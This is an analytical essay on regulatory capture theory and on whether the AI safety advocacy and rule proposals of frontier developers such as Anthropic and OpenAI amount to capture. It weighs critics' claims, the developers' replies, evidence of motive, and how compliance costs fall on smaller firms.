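# Regulatory Capture Arguments About AI Safety Advocacy, and Who Should Have a Say in Governing Powerful AI

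## What regulatory capture is and how it is recognised

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's influence on policymakers leads to policy that harms the public interest. American political scientists and economists developed the idea in the mid-twentieth century, after noticing that agencies meant to control railways, truckers and airlines often seemed to serve their interests instead. People have since applied it to banking supervision before the 2008 financial crisis, to offshore oil drilling and, in the last few years, to artificial intelligence.

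The AI version mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some of them warn that such models could cause a catastrophe, and ask governments for rules. Critics, among them David Sacks while he was advising the White House on AI, reply that these rules would protect the companies that ask for them from rivals, including start-ups and the makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Other critics think that the same companies mostly use their influence to keep rules weak. Both complaints are partly about decision rights, meaning the recognised power to decide whether and how a developer trains, releases, restricts or stops a model. Captured rules and missing rules can both leave that power with a handful of firms.

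### Stigler's theory

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler treated regulation as a good that industries buy from politicians. The state has a power to coerce that no company has. It can tax, and it can forbid new companies to open. A political party needs votes and resources, and an industry can supply both, for instance through campaign money and fundraising.

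Stigler listed four things an industry may want from government: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and price-fixing. He thought a politically powerful industry would usually prefer control over entry to subsidies, because subsidies attract new rivals who take a share of them.

Stigler argued that democracies tolerate regulation that favours an industry because the benefits go to a few firms while the costs are spread over many people. By his estimate, US oil import quotas were costing Americans $5 billion or more a year in higher prices. Divided among roughly 200 million people, that was about $25 each, too little to make it worth learning how an import quota works, let alone organising against one. The quota was worth a great deal to a refinery, so refineries had a much stronger reason to lobby,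 and politicians respond to that effort. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten determined enemies and wins few votes from the people who would have paid for those favours.

By the same logic, industries should do worse politically where the losers are few and organised. Stigler found slight evidence of this in the licensing of veterinarians, which came later in states with a lot of livestock, where farmers had reason to resist it. Political influence also does not simply increase with a firm's size. The smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent.

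Stigler argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it works mainly for their benefit. Few scholars now accept so strong a claim. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that businesses often fight costly new rules and lose, and that the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and telecommunications within about a decade of Stigler's article, which is hard to reconcile with a theory built around entry barriers. ProMarket (2021) gave a fair estimate of what survives of the thesis after fifty years, which is that the industry will get a hearing, while any other interest that wants one has to organise and apply pressure.

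### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The best-known historical example is the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated the economic side of air travel under a 1938 statute. Levine (1976), in *Financial Implications of Regulatory Change in the Airline Industry*, wrote that Congress had passed the statute largely at the request of the airlines, which wanted protection from new competitors because the business was fairly easy to enter. An airline needed a certificate from the Board for every interstate route. Carriers already flying in 1938 received certificates for their existing routes under a "grandfather" provision, while anyone else had to persuade the Board to grant one. Over the next 38 years, no new airline joined the trunk carriers, the large airlines that flew the main national routes, and mergers reduced their number from sixteen to ten.

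The Board also controlled fares. According to Levine, it set them high enough to keep the less efficient airlines in business. The efficient airlines could not charge less, so they competed by offering more frequent flights and roomier cabins. The weaker airlines had to match them, which raised their costs, so they petitioned for higher fares. The Board granted the increases, and the cycle repeated. In the year to August 1975, the trunk carriers reported filling 53 percent of their seats. Levine put the true figure at 39 percent by counting the extra seats that the same planes would probably have carried in an unregulated market.

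Passengers paid for the empty space through higher fares. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, summarised evidence that domestic fares ran as much as 50 to 100 percent above their unregulated level. Yet the airlines did not earn consistently high profits. They spent much of the money competing on service, and some of the rest went to other groups. On Levine's account, aircraft makers sold more planes, lenders carried little risk, and pilots could win higher pay without fear that a cheaper airline would undercut their employer. Some smaller cities also got more dependable service. A rule can therefore cost the public a lot without making its sponsors rich, so profit figures alone are a poor test of capture.

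In the 1970s, few aviation firms supported even a bill that stopped well short of full deregulation, but Congress passed the *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* anyway. Capture was easier to recognise at the Civil Aeronautics Board than in most cases because a separate agency handled air safety by then, so the Board's defenders could not point to crashes that its entry rules had prevented. Defenders of AI rules do appeal to safety, which makes it harder to establish that a barrier to entry causes harm.

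### Two conditions

Modern definitions of regulatory capture usually have two conditions. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an interview study of industry influence on US AI policy, counts a case as capture only if the policy outcome goes against the public interest and industry influence on policymakers produced it.

Capture requires a bad outcome, so influence that serves the public does not count. If a developer persuades a legislature to adopt a rule that leaves people better off, no capture has occurred, however hard the company lobbied for the rule and however much it benefits from it.

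Regulatory capture requires industry influence, so it excludes bad policy with other causes, such as a government's own mistakes. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle described a rule that made petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every smokestack, when a plant-wide target would have achieved as much for less money. Part of his explanation for such rules doesn't depend on industry influence at all, because regulators have their own reasons to prefer uniform rules, which are easy to enforce and leave them fewer decisions to get wrong.

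Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, add a third requirement, intent. The industry must knowingly push regulation away from the public interest. Suppose a developer sincerely believes a licensing scheme will prevent disaster and campaigns for it successfully, but the scheme only keeps rivals out. Wei and colleagues' two-condition definition would count this as capture. Carpenter and Moss's would not, because the developer did not know the scheme would have this effect. The two-condition definition is more useful for judging a rule, since the public loses as much whether or not the company meant to mislead, but blaming the company requires showing intent as well.

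### Rules that are too strict and rules that are too weak

The airlines that wanted more regulation in 1938 are an example of capture by entry barrier, in which established firms obtain strict rules that keep rivals out. In capture by weak rules, firms obtain rules, enforcement or exemptions too weak to protect the public. Carpenter and Moss call this "corrosive" capture and think that most of the alarm of recent decades has been about it. In one of their examples, from the years before the financial crisis, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the national banks and savings institutions they supervised. Such displacement of state law by federal law, which lawyers call preemption, can remove a protection without any state repealing it.

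Carpenter and Moss conjecture that weak rules may also be easier for an industry to win than entry barriers, because lower costs appeal to every firm, while entry barriers hurt some firms and so divide the industry. This is a reason to look for both weak rules and entry barriers. Wei and colleagues observe that most people who talk about capture in AI look only for entry barriers.

The remedy depends heavily on the kind of capture. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies Stigler's reasoning to AI and concludes that legislatures should mostly hold back. He argues that big technology companies will shape any statute meant to constrain them, and that general law on injury, fraud and contract can already deal with most harms. That advice works against capture that creates entry barriers, because there would be no new statute to keep competitors out, but it fails against capture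 that keeps rules weak, because an industry that wanted no statute would get its way.

Even a rule that creates a real barrier to entry should not always be repealed. Carpenter and Moss treat capture as a matter of degree, and compare the captured rule with having no rule. Sometimes the public would be better off without the rule, but they suspect that many captured rules still do more good than harm despite industry influence. One example would be a safety test that catches dangerous products but has a needlessly expensive filing requirement.

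### How influence works

Bribery is the crudest route and, in the United States, probably not the important one. Three others come up constantly in arguments about AI.

Information capture happens when companies shape what policymakers know. Wei and colleagues include cases where firms steer attention toward some problems and away from others, share data selectively or withhold it, or send an agency more submissions than its staff can read. Technical fields are especially vulnerable because the company often holds the only good evidence about its own product.

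Cultural capture occurs when officials come to see a problem as the industry does because they share a background with its people, move in the same social circles or look up to them. James Kwak, the legal scholar who developed the concept, stressed these ties of identity, relationship and status. No one has to offer the officials anything, and they may not notice the influence.

The revolving door is the movement of staff between government and the industry it regulates, in either direction. An official who hopes for a job in the industry may go easy on it, and one who came from the industry may bring its assumptions but also knowledge that the agency badly needs. In 2011 a member of the US Federal Communications Commission left for Comcast, which the commission regulated, little more than a year after casting pivotal votes for a series of industry-friendly decisions. Carpenter and Moss accept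 that capture is plausible in this case but do not treat it as proven.

Capture differs from lobbying, rent-seeking and ordinary reliance on expertise. Lobbying is the attempt to persuade officials, which may fail or may produce a good rule. Rent-seeking is the pursuit of income through political favour instead of through better or cheaper products. It describes a firm's aim, whereas capture requires that the influence succeeded and that the public lost. A regulator that asks engineers at an AI company how their model works is doing its job, and Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable. The risk of capture grows when the agency has no other way to check the answers.

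### Bootleggers and Baptists

The public case for a rule can be sincere even if a company profits from the rule, though people who allege capture often assume it must be a pretence. Yandle's best-known idea shows why. Some American states used to close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they shut down the legal competition for a day. The two groups didn't need a common motive or any contact to support the same law.

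Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), argued that lasting social regulation generally needs both kinds of supporter, one to supply the moral case and one to supply political resources. He also argued that the bootlegger's influence shows in the details of a rule. Bootleggers wanted a ban on Sunday alcohol sales but would have been ruined by a ban on Sunday drinking. Warning signs in a modern rule include exemptions for existing firms, tougher standards for new ones, and a requirement to use a particular technology where a performance target would do. His main example was the US Clean Air Act of 1977, which made every new coal-fired power station install costly scrubbers to clean its smoke, even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed this, as did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, whose western competitors lost the advantage of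 selling cleaner coal.

Sometimes one group plays both parts, making the moral case for a policy and profiting from it. When members of Congress attacked the subsidy for corn-based ethanol, the corn growers' association marked Earth Day 1998 by praising ethanol's benefits for the climate. A safety-focused developer, meaning a frontier developer that publicly warns of catastrophic AI risk and asks for rules against it while building such AI, could be in a similar position. It may fully believe its warning and also stand to gain from the rule. The warning alone does not show which motive explains the developer's support for the rule, so Yandle's advice to read the details still applies.

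The idea has a weakness, which Yandle half admits when he remarks that bootleggers and Baptists seem to be everywhere once the idea is explained. Every regulation moves money around, so somebody always gains. A search for a beneficiary will therefore nearly always succeed, which makes it a weak test of capture.

### What would count as proof

Carpenter and Moss wrote their standard of proof against this kind of easy diagnosis. They ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

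- set out a model of the public interest, specific enough that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong;
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry acted deliberately to get this shift, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Most accusations of capture skip the last step and offer a motive instead. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because such a body would come round to the railways' view as it aged. Writers have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture. But as Carpenter and Moss say, it records only what one man with a stake in the matter predicted, not what the commission went on to do. An email in which an AI executive looked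 forward to a friendly regulator would likewise not show what the regulator did.

Statistics can mislead in a similar way. Stigler found that in the early 1930s, American states with longer railway hauls allowed heavier trucks. He attributed this to the railways' influence, because trucks threatened them mostly on short hauls and so they pressed for tight limits there. Carrigan and Coglianese report a rival explanation from Carpenter that also fits the figures. Thinly populated states have longer railway hauls, and they also have fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger.

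For the Civil Aeronautics Board, cheap and widely available air travel is a reasonable model of the public interest, and there is strong evidence that policy moved away from it. It is harder to show that the airlines caused the shift. Carpenter and Moss say in a footnote that the Board comes closer than any other American case to meeting their standard, but they think proof of the industry's role is still elusive. Levine's history suggests one reason. The airlines did ask for the statute, but they asked during the Depression, when Congress was receptive to limits on competition throughout the economy and had already passed a similar law for trucking. It is hard to say how much the airlines added to Congress's willingness to limit competition.

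If even this case falls short, the standard may be too high. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, calls the definition exceptionally demanding and doubts that any case meets it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss accept that they will miss some real capture, but reply that false alarms are currently far more common. They also concede that citizens and policymakers nearly always have to judge on inconclusive data. For them, the three requirements probably work best as a checklist. An accuser who has shown a harmful shift in policy but not its cause should claim only the shift, which is still worth knowing about.

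The public interest is the most contested item on the list. A 2015 essay in the journal Democracy argued that disagreement over the public interest is what democracies have to work with, in regulation as in everything else. It was answering the worry that nobody can define the public interest, which would make talk of capture little more than an accusation of bad faith that crowds out debate on the merits. In AI, people who think catastrophe very unlikely will see a costly testing rule as a barrier with almost no benefit, while people who think it likely will see a sensible precaution that happens to weigh more on small firms. They can agree on every fact about who lobbied and who profits and still disagree about whether the rule reflects capture.

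## The argument that safety-focused AI developers seek capture

Critics of Anthropic, OpenAI and other safety-focused developers often compress their complaint into a phrase such as "regulatory capture" or "fear-mongering". Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. These developers promote fear of an AI catastrophe.
2. They ask governments for rules in the name of preventing it.
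3. The rules burden rivals more than they burden the developers themselves.
4. The developers intend this effect, or at least foresee it.
5. So safety advocacy concentrates decision rights over AI in a few firms and the state.

Critics rely on different premises, and some have changed their minds. Premise 3 is a factual claim about thresholds and compliance costs, and it needs separate evidence. The other three are mostly about what developers say, what they ask for and why.

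### Who has made the charge

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. According to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023), he proposed a US or global agency that would license the most powerful AI systems. GeekWire reported that he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train such systems, including OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. According to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them".

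A licence controls entry to a market, a favour Stigler expected powerful industries to seek, so suspicion was natural. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, voiced it the next month in an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. The Decoder quotes him as warning against a cartel that big companies would establish through "incorrect claims of AI risk". *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’* (Confino, 2023) reports that he developed the point on a podcast in July, casting the big companies as Yandle's bootleggers. He said they wanted a market in which every AI business would need many lawyers and former officials, and that they hoped to shut out open-source AI as well as start-ups. His precedent was the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law passed after the 2008 financial crisis. He said that bank lawyers and lobbyists helped to write it, and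 that the same giant banks still dominate. He didn't name the AI companies he had in mind, and his firm declined to name them when asked, which made the charge hard to check.

In October 2025, Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, published an essay complaining that many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X, accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blaming it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). The likely trigger was SB 53, a new California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. Anthropic had been the only major AI lab to back it, according to Fortune (2025). Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said the company agreed with the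 administration on many things, and asked whether Sacks had published a federal plan (eWeek, *Anthropic Feud With the White House Exposes Deep Divide on AI Oversight*, 2025).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a week after the attack in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that damaging start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

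The dispute intensified again in August 2026. On *All-In*, a podcast Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei had suggested Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Baker interpreted this as a vision of Anthropic and the US government jointly deciding who could use very powerful AI. Sacks called it "hubristic" and repeated his charge of regulatory capture. Anthropic's head of communications called the story "complete and utter nonsense".

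Baker got the remark second-hand from people he did not name, so it is very weak evidence. When Sholto Douglas of Anthropic disputed it, Baker said instead that serious people in Silicon Valley believed it because it matched Amodei's public messaging. Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself had not directly addressed the remark.

Amodei addressed the charge of capture in a long post on X. He called it a "false choice" that society must either concentrate AI in a few hands through regulation or distribute it widely. He said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies down and favour their smaller competitors. He cited the exemptions in SB 53 and in SB 1047, an earlier California bill about which Anthropic had been ambivalent. He also cited a federal testing process with stricter tests for frontier models than for less advanced models. Sacks replied that such a process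 would amount to "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. He wrote that models would wait in line for approval while China accepted no such constraint.

### Motive and effects

When Sacks attacked Clark, he accused Anthropic of pursuing capture deliberately, as a "strategy". His argument in March 2026 depended less on motive. MRC Free Speech America, a conservative campaign group, quotes him as objecting on *All-In* that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime" in which companies would need Washington's approval to release models or sell chips. He allowed that Anthropic's reasons might be ideological, but still counted the regime as capture because it would favour large firms and leave newcomers facing barriers they could not overcome.

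These are two different arguments, which need different premises.

| Premise | Motive version | Effects version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers promote fear | Needed | Not needed |
| 2. They ask for rules | Needed | Needed, and the request must sway policy |
| 3. The rules burden rivals more | Developers must expect it | Must be true |
| 4. They intend or foresee this | Intent needed | Not needed |

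The motive version of the argument can be correct even if the rules turn out not to harm rivals, because a company can seek capture and fail. The effects version doesn't depend on the company's motives, but it does require evidence that the public is worse off on balance, which Sacks left out.

Several other critics focus on effects rather than motives. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that firms often shape rules to suit their business and that the process "need not be a corrupt one". The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* (July 2026) attacked Amodei's proposals for mandatory testing and chip export controls "regardless of" his motivations. It argued that only wealthy companies could afford independent testing and that a ten-person start-up could not cope with the paperwork. It did not mention that Amodei's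 testing proposal covers only models whose training uses more than a set number of computing operations, which would exempt a small firm that trains only small models.

Dickinson uses an example from outside AI, the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. A wealthy property developer was funding a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators rushed through their own law to head it off, relying partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders. On Dickinson's account, industry groups weakened the bill's toughest provisions and secured favourable definitions rather than trying to kill it, while the large platforms could absorb compliance costs that would drive smaller competitors out. He doesn't accuse anyone of bad faith, because in his telling businesses pressed for a law they could accept and legislators asked the people who understood the technology.

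The example shows how capture could happen without a plot, but it does not fully fit the argument about AI. Softened provisions are capture through weak rules, and the evidence Dickinson cites on small firms is a forecast of their costs, not a count of firms that closed. He also concedes that the law gave users meaningful new rights, so it is not clear that the public lost.

Critics sometimes switch between claims about motive and claims about effect without saying so. Sacks accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy in October 2025, set motive aside in March 2026, and was again alleging a strategy by August. A reply to one claim then looks like an evasion of the other. Amodei's statement that harming start-ups makes no sense for Anthropic is about motive and doesn't show that SB 53 leaves them unharmed. Proof of high compliance costs would not show that anyone at Anthropic wanted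 them.

### Why safety rules are vulnerable to capture

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture. His argument does not depend on any one company's conduct. The paper describes the harms and injustices that captured safety rules could create, and finds existing proposals for preventing them inadequate. It defines capture as the use of economic or political power to turn regulation into unjust enrichment. This definition is closer to the motive version, since a company that exerts its power to enrich itself does so on purpose.

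Dickinson takes from Metcalf three features of the AI industry that make capture more likely. The technology changes quickly, so regulators have to keep returning to the companies to update their knowledge. Developers know far more about their models than any agency does, which exposes agencies to information capture. Money and computing power are concentrated in a few firms, which gives them the advantage in organising that Stigler described. Dickinson adds that dominant firms often present their own internal practices as the industry's "best practices". A rule that copies those practices costs the dominant firms little but may be expensive for a competitor that builds its systems differently.

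Safety rules are also hard to judge by their results, because the absence of a catastrophe may mean that a rule prevented one or that one was never likely. Voters therefore cannot easily tell a useful precaution from a useless one, but they like the idea of precaution. Metcalf notes that surveys find between 62 and 79 percent of the public in favour of regulating AI. This makes safety rules very good cover for a firm that wants a barrier to entry.

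An analysis by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, offers a reason AI developers might seek capture. It describes a market in which the lead at the frontier has alternated among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80 percent since 2023. This competition benefits customers but puts pressure on incumbents, who might turn to the state for protection. They may also want to help shape the rules because they expect something worse if they stay out.

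All this makes capture plausible but does not prove it. The R Street analysis names no safety rule that an incumbent has obtained through capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which is no more favorable to a central regulator, says that large technology firms have often exploited existing regulation instead of trying to create new barriers to competition. Two of Metcalf's conditions, superior knowledge and concentrated resources, would help a developer just as much if it wanted weak rules.

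### Do they promote fear?

Safety-focused developers do warn of catastrophe. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei writes that AI already poses real risks to cybersecurity, that biological risks may soon follow, and that serious risks from AI acting autonomously "may not be far behind". He adds that the most powerful systems may eventually look less like aeroplanes and more like weaponisable nuclear material. The Washington Examiner piece quotes the nuclear comparison as a prospect of Armageddon but leaves out what comes next, where Amodei says policymakers should not get ahead of themselves and should design rules for the dangers now emerging.

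"Promoting fear", though, implies not just warning people but trying to alarm them beyond what the evidence supports, and the 2023 hearing is weak evidence of that. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out an old sentence of Altman's, which called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and asked about his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs, and was optimistic about them. Only after another witness, the New York University professor Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear did Altman say that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". Altman also had no AI company to protect when he wrote the quoted sentence in February 2015, about ten months before OpenAI announced its founding.

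Amodei denies that he has frightened the public. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports him saying that his essays give as much room to benefits as to risks, that social media clips focus on the gloomy parts, and that people dislike AI mainly because they have distrusted companies and governments for decades. He may be right about the distrust, but that doesn't show how much his warnings add to it.

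The developers' warnings about jobs are harder to interpret. Amodei had predicted that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Ma notes that he and Altman both softened their tone as their companies headed for stock market listings. Fortune (2026) reported in June that both had withdrawn the warnings, but this overstates Amodei's change, since he still called lasting and significant job loss a "decent possibility" in an essay that month. If commercial pressure did cause the change of tone, critics can fairly conclude that business needs shape what these companies say in public. But that pressure would have made the companies sound less alarmed, the opposite of what premise 1 suggests. Frightening people helps a developer only if the fear leads to useful rules before it drives away investors and customers.

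If a developer stands to gain from warning about AI, that is a reason to check with others, but it has no bearing on whether the warning is true. Two weeks after Altman testified, he and Amodei signed a one-sentence public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both university scientists, signed it too. The academics' agreement shows that the companies did not invent the worry to sell a licensing scheme, though it does not establish that the risk is high, and other academics think it is not.

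Some people outside the companies also reach conclusions that no developer would welcome. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, as saying it would be better if nobody were progressing towards superintelligence. Stopping that work would end Anthropic's main business.

The accusers also have commercial interests. When Andreessen made his charge, he sat on the board of Meta, which was releasing open-weight models. His firm, a16z, invests in start-ups that new rules might burden, and has since presented its political programme as a defence of such companies against entrenched incumbents. Baker is an investor, and Sacks came to government from venture capital. A commercial stake isn't enough reason to dismiss their view of the rules or Amodei's view of the risk.

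People other than investors also make this complaint. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and favours stronger regulation, argues that official interest in existential risk ended up strengthening the government's ties to the technology industry. It also objects that most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and led by industry. The institute shares Andreessen's suspicion of the safety agenda but fears nearly the opposite outcome, too little binding law.

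### Do they ask for rules?

Premise 2 is true, and the requests have grown. Altman asked for licences in 2023. Anthropic spent the next two years mostly asking for transparency, and helped pass disclosure laws in California and New York. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei goes much further, asking for mandatory tests of models above a compute threshold. A qualified third party would test them in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aeroplane.

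Sacks's phrase "permissioning regime", from three months earlier, therefore fairly describes the direction, at least for the largest models. But the developers want different policies, so a charge that fits Anthropic's requests may not fit OpenAI's. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed a letter in July 2026, organised by the chipmaker Nvidia, supporting open-weight models. Three days later Amodei called for mandatory testing and tighter controls on chips.

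Anthropic started by asking for disclosure rather than binding licences, but this is weak evidence that it wasn't trying to shut out rivals. A company with that aim would presumably have asked for licences as early as possible if it thought it could get them. If it saw no chance, it would have behaved much as Anthropic did. Amodei says milder measures "felt like all that was possible" at the time. He also argues that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so early legislation might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real danger.

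### Do they intend to exclude rivals?

Premise 4 is met if the companies either intend the effect or foresee it, but foresight alone does little to support the charge of capture. Critics have been telling these companies since 2023 that safety rules will hurt small rivals, so nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI can claim to be surprised if they do. But a drug company that supports mandatory clinical trials also foresees that some small competitors will be unable to pay for them, and this alone does not make the requirement a scheme to exclude those competitors.

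The serious accusation is that these developers intend to capture their regulators, but there is little direct evidence of such intent. No critic mentioned here has produced an internal document or a witness to a plan. Albergotti, the technology editor of Semafor, judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", though one journalist's impression is weak evidence.

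Amodei's point that start-ups are Anthropic's customers does not answer the capture argument, which concerns rivals that train their own models. Most of those start-ups build products on Claude, Anthropic's model, and do not compete with it. His account of the two California bills is more relevant. Both bills exempted smaller companies, and he says Anthropic objected that the threshold in SB 1047 was too low. A firm trying to exclude rivals would want a low threshold, because it would cover more of them.

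Bayes' rule gives a way to think about how far such behaviour should change anyone's mind. The odds of one explanation over another, after seeing some evidence, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. Suppose a developer supports safety rules either because it wants to reduce a risk ("sincerity") or because it wants to keep rivals out ("exclusion"), and the evidence is that it backs a rule that exempts small firms. The numbers that follow are invented.

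Suppose a sincere developer would back such a rule 80 percent of the time. A developer trying to exclude competitors might do so 50 percent of the time, because the exemption makes the bill easier to pass and very small firms were never much of a threat. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. An observer who began at even odds should move to 1.6 to 1, or about 62 percent for sincerity. A sceptic who began at 20 percent should move to about 29 percent. Support for the rule is therefore some evidence of sincerity, but not enough to settle the question for either of them.

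The result depends mostly on the assumed 50 percent chance that an excluding developer would accept the exemption. If that chance were only 10 percent, the ratio would be 8, and the first observer should end up at about 89 percent. If an excluding developer would accept the exemption as readily as a sincere one, the ratio would be 1 and no observer should change their estimate. The size of the exemption therefore matters, because an excluding developer would lose little by exempting only firms too small to compete, but exempting its nearest challengers would defeat its purpose.

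By the same reasoning, support for a rule that hurt the leading developers but spared the firms catching up would be stronger evidence of sincerity. Amodei says Anthropic favours such a rule. In his August post, he described Anthropic's preferred reading of the letter "Pacing the Frontier", under which the very best models would advance more slowly while challengers remained unconstrained. For now that is a stated preference, and it would be stronger evidence if Anthropic spent money and political effort on such a bill and kept supporting it once passage looked likely.

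The critics' best answer is that a company can be sincere about safety and still shut out rivals, making it both Baptist and bootlegger. The R Street analysis accepts that many safety advocates are "undoubtedly sincere" but argues that the rules raise rivals' costs regardless. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, makes a related point from the opposite camp. Albergotti reports that Shapira agrees Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried about whether AI will stay aligned with human aims, but thinks the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can work on while it builds the technology.

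A developer's safety advocacy could serve its commercial interests without any cynicism. Mandatory testing, strict liability for harm, a cap on model size, and a halt to development might all reduce the same risk. The developer's staff will find some of these measures more reasonable than others, and probably not the ones that would close the company. They lobby for what they believe in, while the measures that would cost the company most have no comparable budget behind them. Commercial interests can therefore influence which measures staff honestly support. Examining their sincerity would not detect this influence, so the way to look for it is to compare what the developer supports with what its stated fears would justify.

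This is a good reply, but anyone who makes it gives up the accusation of fear-mongering and the implication that the warnings are a pretence. That leaves the effects version of the argument, which depends on premise 3 and on whether the public loses.

### Who would hold the power

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion needs another step. A rule can burden rivals without giving the surviving firms more decision rights. Under Amodei's testing proposal, Anthropic would lose decision rights, because the government could veto the release of a model that the company may now release when it likes. The firms would gain power only if the rule left fewer of them in the market, or if they came to control the agency that held the veto.

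Any concentration of power caused by regulation also has to be compared with what would happen without it. Amodei argues that AI concentrates power regardless of the law, because better models require ever more computing power and few companies can afford it. He thinks open-weight models help only somewhat, because whoever has the most chips can still do the most with them. He also thinks fair institutions can spread power out, just as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. Webull summarises Baker's opposing view that leaving powerful AI with a small group of companies and governments could be more dangerous than distributing it widely. According to Sacks, Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while his critics think it is "too powerful to centralize".

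Both sides describe a real danger. An agency that approves models could be partisan, slow or friendly to the firms it knows best, and Amodei himself calls for safeguards against political favouritism in his proposal. But without such an agency, a handful of developers decide for themselves what to train and release. Kahn offers restaurants and cars as industries that remain competitive under safety rules, and notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so it is weak evidence about an industry that would be concentrated even without regulation.

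Sacks also has an argument against pre-approval that doesn't depend on capture. When a Chinese model, Kimi K3, topped a coding leaderboard in July 2026, he argued that America was "tying itself in knots" and could lose the AI race, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He could accept that Anthropic is sincere, and even that its rules spare small firms, and still oppose them for slowing the leading American companies. That objection would be about the drawbacks of safety rules rather than regulatory capture.

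## Whether the safety rules they support shut out smaller rivals

Premise 3 of the capture argument is that safety rules burden rivals more than the developers who ask for them. This is probably true of only some rules. Licensing requirements could keep competitors out, and so could making developers liable for changes other people make to their models. California's and New York's disclosure laws are much less likely to do so, because they exempt companies with modest revenue from the expensive duties.

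### Fixed costs and exemptions

Much of the cost of complying with a safety rule does not grow with the company. Lawyers and engineers need about as long to write a safety plan for a model with one million users as for a model with a hundred million. Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs every developer $10 million a year. That is about 0.015 percent of revenue for a company with $65 billion in revenue, 2 percent for one with $500 million, and all of the revenue of a start-up with $10 million.

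Now suppose the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. The start-up pays nothing, and the giant pays the same as before. The burden is heaviest for a company just above the line, which spends a share of its revenue about 130 times as large as the giant's. If this company grows from $499 million to $501 million, it gains $2 million in sales but owes $10 million in compliance costs. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs about $50 million in new sales to cover that bill. It might put off growing, or sell itself to a larger company that already has compliance staff.

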